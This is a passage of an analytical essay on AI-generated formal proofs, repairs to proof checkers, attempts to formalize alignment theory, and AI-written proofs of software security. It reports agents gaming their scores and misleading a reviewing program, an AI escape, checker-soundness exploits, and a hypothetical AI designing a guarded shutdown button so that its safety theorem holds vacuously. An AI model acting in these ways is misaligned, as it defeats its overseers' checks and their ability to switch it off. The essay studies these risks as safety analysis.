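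A reader can catch that in one line, but some statements depend on many definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not tailor it to his proof.

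Even a statement that experts wrote with great care can let in a proof they did not want. The official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, has an option that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses this option, with a force contrived for the purpose. Most experts had cared about the case without one, Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. "The Clay problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, but the main problem was not. (On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution.)

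This is the year's most instructive episode for safety. Nobody had to cheat, the proof was valid, and the specification had been public for 26 years, with people who had every reason to read it closely. The gap in it resulted in a dispute about a prize. A safety specification would usually be newer, describe something messier and have fewer readers, and a similar gap in it could let through a dangerous design.

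The second test is whether the code compiles on somebody else's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, which has 175,187 modules, and all got the same file of raw proof data. Anybody with a large enough machine can repeat this test, but few individuals own one.

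The third test is whether the code proves the statement that people inspected. An author could show readers a correct definition in one file but use a different one with the same name in the proof. The defense is a short, separate file that contains only the statement and depends on nothing outside Mathlib. Rute (2025) had urged Lean users to supply such files because they give a checker a clear target. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote the file and compared it with what Alpöge had proved using two independent tools, both of which found an exact match.

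The last test is whether the checker itself made a mistake, and in 2026 that was a live question.

### Repairing the checker

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and a single one is enough to prove anything. Suppose the checker accepts both P and "not P". An attacker can derive "P or the Riemann hypothesis" from P, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. "Not P" then rules out the first half, which leaves the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel bug described in Lean's July release notes made this kind of attack possible.

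AI systems had become very good at finding bugs, and people used them to find several in Lean's kernel, in independent checkers of Lean proofs and in other proof software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), written by one of the programmers involved, describes the response. Lean's developers had always advised users to run important proofs through several checkers, reasoning that a bug in one would probably not be in the others. They now encouraged people to write many more checkers, and a public comparison lists 36. They also simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write.

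Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. He first tried something more modest, asking Claude to help him build a checker that would translate each Lean expression into a set and justify every step in set theory. This would have established soundness separately for each proof it accepted. After a few weeks the checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to use. He abandoned it for con-leche, which has a general proof covering every run.

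He had only just finished it when Alpöge published. The community ran the Riemann proof through Lean's own kernel, two verified checkers (con-leche and one other) and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. They used an export of the proof that contains data and no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. This still requires some trust, because the guarantee for the verified checkers assumes that set theory is consistent, and some program had to check the proofs about the checkers. But a false proof would have had to pass all of the checkers.

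Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to, and he dismisses some reports as publicity stunts. But the agents of 2026 could usually do the mathematics honestly, so his observation is weak evidence about how a hostile system would behave when faced with a statement that is false or that it cannot prove.

Alice's argument that her machine is safe depends entirely on the verifier, so these repairs matter more to her than any of the theorems. She could now prove that the verifier works correctly instead of assuming it. Bob could still worry about the hardware it runs on and about who wrote the statement being proved.

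### General systems did the work

The companies' own descriptions point to general-purpose models. OpenAI attributed its August results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model", which also wrote the Lean proofs. It has since released that line as GPT-6 Astra, which translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. The October papers came from what OpenAI calls an internal frontier model, the same one that solved Navier–Stokes, and the company says it is working toward a release. Anthropic used versions of Claude throughout. Either company may have given its models much extra training in mathematics, but neither built a model limited to mathematics.

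More specialized systems also succeeded. Axiom's prover formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and George Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent that tests each step of a proof in Lean as it goes. The agent solved nine open problems of the kind Paul Erdős used to pose, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). A language model still supplies the agent's ideas and Lean filters them, so the agent is a small working example of confinement by output.

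None of the year's biggest results therefore came from an AI that was only able to do mathematics and code. This is as expected if Yudkowsky is right, but it supports his view only modestly, because AI companies want general systems for commercial reasons and had little reason to try narrower ones. There is one argument that breadth mattered. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and a model that had never read human mathematics would have had to rediscover it.

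That obstacle may be shrinking. Alpöge's library depends only on Mathlib, so whatever it uses from those 50 years now exists in a form that a program can check. Williams thinks its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean that humans have ever written. A prover trained only on formal proofs could now learn from far more material than existed a year ago. Nobody knows whether it would come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the new material came from a general system.

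Williams raises another possibility, that the kind of intelligence these proofs need doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and code. AI might then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with everyday tasks like planning a wedding. Such an AI could still be dangerous, because breaking into computers is also work with code. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the spring didn't need everyday planning skills to do so. A system limited to mathematics and code would be passively safe only if its coding ability stopped well short of hacking, which is hard to arrange for a system meant to write secure software.

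The Riemann proof is the best demonstration so far of confinement by output. Strangers accepted a 17-million-line argument in a day without understanding it or trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. But nobody confined the output. Alpöge exchanged ideas with Claude for months. More than half of OpenAI's October papers were prose with no Lean code, and the company added summaries of the model's reasoning.

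Mathematicians now want to read the proof for its ideas. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent, said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. But the proof is 17 million lines long and could have been written in countless equally valid ways, which makes it the wide channel that Christiano warned about. There is no sign that Claude hid anything in it. An operator who took the worry seriously would have to keep the proof from readers, and would learn only that the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians already believed.

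### What the theorems changed outside mathematics

Alice was right about the speed of progress in AI mathematics. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Bob had disputed only whether this progress would help save the world.

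So far the practical effects are small. The clearest example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used for years to argue that certain problems are hard. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* finds that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Szeider confirms that the statement proved in Lean is a correct form of the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound, but it covers only what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't show a speedup on inputs of practical size. Other algorithms may do better, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

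The other results are also a long way from use. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, expects any applications of the Navier–Stokes proof to be years away, if they come at all. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said that even they had gained little from the proof. Understanding does sometimes follow. By October, human experts had worked through and understood an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician quoted that month in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called the implications "staggering". The same work for the Riemann hypothesis itself will probably take years.

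Williams discusses the consequences for AI capability. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams adds that the skill behind such a proof resembles the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, so the same systems may speed up AI development, though he stresses that nobody knows. If that is right, the year's mathematics has made Bob's problem more urgent. But the better checkers are a real, if indirect, gain for safety, and Snider hopes people will apply the same ability to alignment.

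That hope is limited because the theorems came from precise questions that mathematicians had spent generations writing down but could not answer. Riemann posed his question in 1859, the Millennium problems date from 2000, and OpenAI had thousands of stated problems to give its model in October. Bob complained that his own field had hardly any such questions.

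## Asking a prover to solve the theory of alignment

The obvious reply to Bob is that safety researchers should write the missing questions themselves. They would turn the open problems of alignment into formal statements, give these to a superhuman prover, and accept only answers that pass a proof checker, so the prover's goals would hardly matter, as with Alice's machine.

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post that an undergraduate wrote in December 2024, argues for preparing early. The undergraduate had the impression that safety researchers thought theoretical work would pay off only if advanced AI was a long way off. The post argues that some AI abilities improve faster than others, and that formal mathematics should be among the fastest because a proof checker gives an AI an unusually clear training signal. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard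 at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI had just announced that its o3 model had made a big jump on hard mathematics questions. The post suggests there might soon be a period when researchers could consult something like a brilliant mathematician on demand, while AI was still poor at long independent projects, and the scarce skill would be asking good questions.

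The author thought researchers had two or three months to get ready. In that time, the author wanted each area of safety theory to agree on formal definitions of the things it studies, without spending time formalizing proofs of known theorems. Each researcher was also supposed to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would waste a week or two deciding what to ask when a stronger prover came out. The author wanted researchers to insist on formal verification, since most models of the time hid or played down flaws in proofs they could not finish.

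A commenter agreed with the general direction but thought the period could easily last several years. The first big results came about a year and a half later, in 2026. OpenAI's model then produced results on about one in eleven of the problems it received in October. At that rate, 1,000 safety questions would yield about 90 answers, though the rate might be lower for safety because OpenAI's problems came from fields with long experience in posing them.

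### The missing vocabulary

When a reader asked to see the question bank, the author replied that it did not exist because there was not yet a language for asking the questions. The author had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalized most of the relevant objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (situations where no player can gain by changing strategy alone). The author started a project to define them, but it quickly became too big for one student whose winter break was over.

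AI has since made this kind of work much cheaper. Clark (2026, *Import AI 478*) describes how the safety start-up Resolution had AI agents formalize the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem about replacing a shape that has sharp points with a smooth one. The theorem matters to singular learning theory, which tries to use the geometry of a network's possible settings to explain how the network will behave on new inputs. A researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that followed the existing literature. An AI then managed other agents that did the mathematics and wrote the Lean code. They produced about 600,000 lines in a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

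Others have formalized some of the basic tools of statistical learning theory. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) adds a branch of information theory and explains that without shared definitions, an AI verifying a new proof usually starts from scratch and writes another very long one. The researchers themselves checked the definitions and theorem statements before they let AI complete the proofs. This is the right way to divide the work with an untrusted prover, and it leaves people with much less to do than writing the whole library.

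### Rare failures, from a worry to a disproof

Even with a good vocabulary, researchers need a safety question worth asking. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has one that began as an informal worry and became a precise conjecture, which an AI then disproved.

The worry is that a model could pass every test and still do something terrible on an input that nobody tried. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, start from a simple training scheme for a model M:

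1. Build a detector C that gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. This could be a group of language models that investigate each output.
2. Search for a distribution D of inputs that makes the average of C(M(x)) as high as possible. This average is the probability that M does something catastrophic on an input x drawn from D.
3. At the same time, train M to make that average as low as possible.

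The scheme can only train away failures that the search finds. Random testing can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a trillion, a developer would need about three trillion random tests without a failure.

ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's inner workings, without waiting for a failure. For example, a network with a single neuron might take a random number X from the standard bell curve and output 2X if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Someone could estimate its average output by running it 10,000 times, with a typical error of about 0.01. Or they could calculate the average from the neuron's weight, 2, as 2/√(2π), which is about 0.798. ARC calls the second approach a mechanistic estimator. In a deeper network,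 the inputs to later layers no longer follow a bell curve, so the estimator usually has to approximate.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation that starts from a random input, some mechanistic estimator of the average output does at least as well as random sampling. Neyman and colleagues call this a "semi-formalization" of the belief behind their research. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) turned part of the problem into a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write a program that must estimate a random network's average output, given its weights. The network has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and almost 590,000 weights.

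ARC also had a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling. The squared error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so its total over every n grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which requires its squared error to shrink slightly faster than 1/n.

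*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) presents estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating what fraction of all possible combinations of yes/no choices satisfy a random list of conditions like those in 3-SAT. But the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof while OpenAI was collaborating with ARC.

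This is close to the hope expressed in the 2024 post. Concern about safety led people to ask a precise question, and an AI answered it. ARC now knows not to look for a speedup that works everywhere, but its original principle still stands.

### What a developer would learn from a proof

If a prover established the original principle, a developer would know that good estimators exist but would not have one for any particular model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to build and use one. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and convert that structure into advice for the estimator. They would then use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that probability.

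Much of this is still missing. For instance, the estimators in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) work on problems with no learned parameters. These problems are more like an untrained network than a trained one, but trained networks are the ones that could be dangerous, and they contain structure that nobody designed.

Even a perfect estimator's probability would depend on the detector C and the distribution D. If C misses a subtle kind of harm, or D leaves out situations the model will encounter in use, the calculated probability could be correct and still mislead the developer. C and D are part of the specification, and ARC's theorem would not establish whether they are right. A developer might be able to define C exactly for something narrow, such as opening a forbidden file, but deciding whether an outcome is catastrophic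 requires a judgment about the world.

A theorem could still offer a guarantee that testing cannot. Training a model to lower an estimate pushes it toward any network with a low estimate, including networks on which the estimator is wrong. A proved limit on the estimator's error would rule out larger errors on every network the theorem covers, however strongly training optimized for a low estimate.

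Better theory would not by itself be a pivotal act, because it protects people only from the systems of developers who use it. It could come closer to being one if it made safe systems as cheap and capable as unsafe ones, so that developers had little reason to build the unsafe kind. But someone who was careless or wanted a dangerous system could still ignore it.

### Is stating the theorem the hard part?

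ARC's experience supports part of Bob's complaint. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022, and attributed most of this to a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. Someone had to see that this goal was connected to catastrophic failures and could be stated mathematically, which a prover that only settles stated theorems would not have done.

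However, Bob treats stating theorems and proving them as separate jobs, while at ARC work on each helps the other. Winer describes how the matching sampling principle produced many concrete technical problems, and how work on those problems clarified the larger picture, which led to more technical progress. A researcher with a fast prover can try a definition, learn that it has an absurd consequence and replace it the same week. The failure of ARC's stronger conjecture is a result of this kind, since researchers learned from it which version of the idea to give up.

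So Bob's estimate that the machine would put his field a week or a month ahead looks too low for work that already resembles mathematics, but it may be about right for questions such as what it means for an AI to deceive someone or to respect a person's wishes. Nobody has a formal version of these questions that most researchers would accept, and a prover can't be useful until somebody proposes one. Testing many candidate definitions would help only if people could recognize the right one.

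It is hard to say how much of alignment belongs to each group. One disproof in one organization's research program is good evidence that the first group isn't empty, but we can learn little from it about the second, which includes some of the most important questions.

### When the AI chooses the theorem

If people are slow to think up theorems, they could ask the AI to propose them. In the Arbital dialogue, Alice suggested this, and Bob replied that it would give the AI a rich output channel again. The AI's choice among many interesting theorems conveys more than the single bit of a yes/no answer, and a page-long design could carry thousands.

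There is a worse problem than hidden messages, which is that the AI would be writing its own specification. Suppose researchers want an AI that people can always switch off, and an untrusted prover proposes a design along with this safety theorem:

*For every time t, if someone presses the shutdown button at time t, then the system is off at time t + 1.*

The prover also supplies a valid proof, and every checker accepts it. But the design guards the button so well that nobody can press it. The theorem is true because its "if" part never applies. The false version of the twin prime conjecture was easy to prove for the same reason, but here people would be relying on the result to keep them safe.

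The researchers could add a condition that the system must never influence whether anyone presses the button. They would have to define "influence", which requires a mathematical description of the system, the button and the people near it. They would also have to decide which kinds of influence to forbid, since a system that answers its operators' questions honestly influences their decision to press the button. An AI that wrote these definitions could leave a gap that suited it, and readers might not notice.

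The danger depends on what people do with the AI's proposal. If the AI suggests a theorem about random networks, and researchers can read the statement and see why they want it, a proof is as trustworthy as it would be for a theorem they had proposed themselves. The AI does gain some influence over what they study, much as it could by withholding answers. A design is riskier because people would build and run it, and it may have many properties that no theorem covers.

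ARC's counterexample shows what people lose by keeping the channel narrow. In principle, a sealed machine could have delivered the same verdict in one bit if somebody had written the conjecture formally. But researchers would have learned only that their idea failed, whereas a counterexample can also help them see why it failed and how to fix it.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce "catastrophically misleading" safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming to sabotage it. Their errors could lead people to trust a badly misaligned system.

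### Judging proposals that have no score

If AI supplies the proposals, someone has to pick out the good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, most of them on questions it had worked out from real research plans. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test kept 92 comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

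The human figure is weaker than it looks. Before discussion, different researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion for high-confidence judgments, and to 77% after the filter for large gaps in score. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the people could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the test's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, because the test has so few comparisons.

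Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at carrying out tasks does not seem to guarantee skill at choosing research.

A larger test had a similar result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models came close on broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well an AI predicts other researchers' work, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

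The low agreement among people matters at least as much as the models' scores for the plan to let an AI propose theorems. If experienced researchers barely agree at first about which empirical proposals are better, they are unlikely to reliably screen an untrusted AI's definitions of safety.

### Research that has a score

AI does far better when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results.

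The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a method raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% of test cases, it closed half of the gap to 100%. A method scored zero if it made no progress on even one of several tests, so the agents had to improve on all of them. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

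For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a person.

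They also tried a task closer to the real problem of using one model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar contrast in general AI research. When the problem and the score were fixed, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to match the best human experts' result with less than half the computing they used. Choosing experiments also takes research judgment, but a bad choice shows up in the score within hours, while a model that picks the wrong safety proposal gets no feedback that fast.

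### Whether a score counts as a check

A good score for a training method is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only the cases somebody tested, and a proof covers every case in its statement. This work therefore suits an AI confined to mathematics and code less well than it might seem to, even though training methods are code and a program computes most of the score. In some of the tests, the scoring program is a language model that judges free-form answers, so the score depends on that model's judgment rather than a mechanical check.

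The capability check in Chen and colleagues' study let through errors below a certain size, which would be unacceptable in a proof checker. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it was too noisy to reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although the model's score for following instructions fell in every case, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

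An AI can also cheat to raise its score. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In one case study in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the score.

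The output can also carry a lot of unchecked information. An agent that trains a model produces a program and billions of numbers that no one can read, and the tests cover only some of the model's behavior. This is useful research by a general AI under supervision, but it does not meet the standard of confinement by output.

ARC's contest comes closer to that standard. An entry is an ordinary program, which the organizers can run in a sandbox on new random networks to measure its error. An entrant with bad goals could gain little by submitting a program that estimates accurately, as long as people use only its estimates and know it was tested only on random networks.

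Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people should be most optimistic about automating work they can judge by experiments, formal methods or both, and that doing a great deal of this work could help them automate the rest safely. The plan depends on how much this work helps with the rest. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants many more scored safety tasks, but lists some things that are hard to score. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising. They also need to know whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which nobody can test before those models exist.

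## Proving that the world's software is secure

Software security suits a prover better than alignment theory does, because some of the most valuable security properties are easy to state. For example, a program that opens files from strangers should never crash or touch memory outside its own, whatever the file contains. Many programs break this rule, and attackers use these errors to take over other people's computers. If AI could prove that important software has no such flaws, an escaped AI like OpenAI's agents in the spring would find far fewer ways in. So would a thief trying to copy a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up.

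### From a test to a theorem

Developers already look for these errors by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of partly random inputs and watching for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each test needs an entry point, a short function that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Debian's 77-line file *cjson_read_fuzzer.c* contains one for cJSON, a C library that reads JSON, a common text format for data. The function receives some bytes and their length, has the library parse them as JSON and write the result out again, and then frees the memory.

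A clean run of the fuzzer shows only that the program did not crash on the inputs it tried. The corresponding theorem keeps the same function but covers every input up to some size:

*For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code to stop the program if something has gone wrong. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing will never cover them all. A proof can, because it follows the code instead of the individual inputs. Suppose part of a parser looks for the quotation mark that ends a piece of text. The input's bytes are numbered from 0 to size − 1.

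1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is less than size, look at byte i. If that byte is not a quotation mark, add 1 to i and repeat this step.
3. Copy the first i bytes into a space with room for exactly size bytes.

The copy is safe if i is never greater than size. At the start i is 0, so the condition holds. The program adds 1 to i only when i is less than size, so afterwards i is at most size. The same reasoning applies to every repetition, so this short proof covers inputs of any length.

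Now suppose the programmer wrote "if i is at most size" in step 2. On an input with no closing quotation mark, the program would read byte number size, which is just past the end. Well-formed files would never trigger this bug, and a fuzzer would trigger it only by producing a file without the closing mark. Someone trying to prove the theorem would get stuck at step 2, because nothing guarantees that byte i exists.

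Without a limit on size, the theorem could be false, because a computer's counters wrap around after some largest value and its memory can run out. Real parsers contain many loops like this one, and they also reserve and release memory as they run. A prover has to find a fact like "i is never greater than size" for each loop, which makes the proofs long.

### 239 entry points in a few weeks

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied this method to real libraries in October 2026. Claude proved no-crash theorems for 239 entry points in 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries within a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team expressed the expected result of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, a proof checker like Lean's, checked them against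 those properties. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 per entry point on average. At that average, the proof for a test like cJSON's would be almost 10,000 times as long as the test file, though most of the work would concern the library code that the test calls.

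Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Where a bug made the theorem false, the code had to change before the theorem could be proved, so Claude wrote patches. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. A specification may be unproved because the program has a bug or because the proof is hard to find.

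The theorems apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a chip design far less common than those in ordinary computers and phones. They assume that each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. They also cover only the chosen entry points, so a library can still have bugs elsewhere.

cJSON shows how much this can leave out. In July 2026 a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) carried a report of 33 security issues in the library. Joshua Rogers, who found them with AI and some manual testing, wrote that they affected every version up to 1.7.19 and that all were still in the current code. The 77-line test calls the functions that parse, print and delete JSON, but cJSON has others, including functions that compare documents. A theorem about that one test could be true while flaws elsewhere in the library let an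 attacker in.

Even proofs that no program can crash would leave many attacks possible. A login program that accepts every password can run without crashing. This is a logic bug, an error in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody must write the rules down before a proof can rule these bugs out.

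### Proving that messages stay private

In November, Google DeepMind proved properties much closer to what users care about. Its target was libsignal, the reference code for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs of four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** When two phones first make contact, they agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot learn.
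- **Authentication:** A stranger cannot pose as one of the two parties.
- **Forward secrecy:** Someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** After such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh secrets.

Forward secrecy and post-compromise security come from a mechanism called a ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys. In simplified form, each phone computes key 6 from key 5 with a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and then deletes key 5. A thief who copies key 6 cannot recover key 5. The thief could still calculate key 7, so the phones regularly mix in new random secrets. A programmer could break these protections without causing a crash, for instance by forgetting to delete key 5.

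AlphaProof Code is a team of AI agents based on DeepMind's Gemini. One agent writes the specifications under human guidance. Others write proofs about machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the summary of the company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), mentions only "over three million". The proofs rely on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. The work took four weeks, and humans had to review only about 1% of the code, according to Schock's German article *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

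There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, which is an impressive ratio. But the 26,000 trusted lines would fill a book of some 500 pages, and they are nearly five times as long as the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, which were already hard to audit. An AI also helped to write them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

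The proofs also depend on assumptions about cryptography. DeepMind gives two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the right key, so it can expose errors in how the protocol uses keys but not weaknesses in the encryption itself. A computational proof allows the attacker to do any feasible calculation, and typically shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's encryption are that hard. If an AI solved one of them, the proofs would remain valid but attackers might be able to read the messages.

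DeepMind tested the system by reintroducing two previously fixed bugs into an isolated copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more useful than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also mean that the prover wasn't good enough. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they show little about errors that nobody has thought to specify.

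Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. However, they analyzed a small program, not the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the program handles one-to-one sessions and messages, and that the proofs do not cover all of libsignal. An attacker who can read a phone's screen can also see messages without breaking the encryption.

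### What people managed without AI

People had already proved important software correct by hand. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. This is much stronger than a proof that the code never crashes, because it also rules out logic bugs that violate the specification.

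Little software has a proof like this because writing one takes so much labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the seL4 proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C. At that rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, the proofs for Signal would have taken 650 person-years and the ones by Anthropic and Theorem 18,000. These figures overstate the labor saved, because AI can write long, repetitive proofs and the seL4 proof had to establish a stronger property. But even if the AI proofs are fifty times too long, the 18,000 person-years becomes 360, still far more than anyone had spent on these libraries.

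People could in principle have done this work without AI, but in practice only for a few programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this change and argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when proofs took years, people had reason to assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, because researchers had staked that work and their reputations on it. Other experts reviewed seL4 and built on it, and it still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is more than any such community can examine. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of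 just calling software "formally verified".

The largest programs cannot yet be proved secure. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the internals of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. Agents have finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of the code that can usefully be checked. They also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of these bugs let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt memory. A web browser or an operating system is many times larger than CPython.

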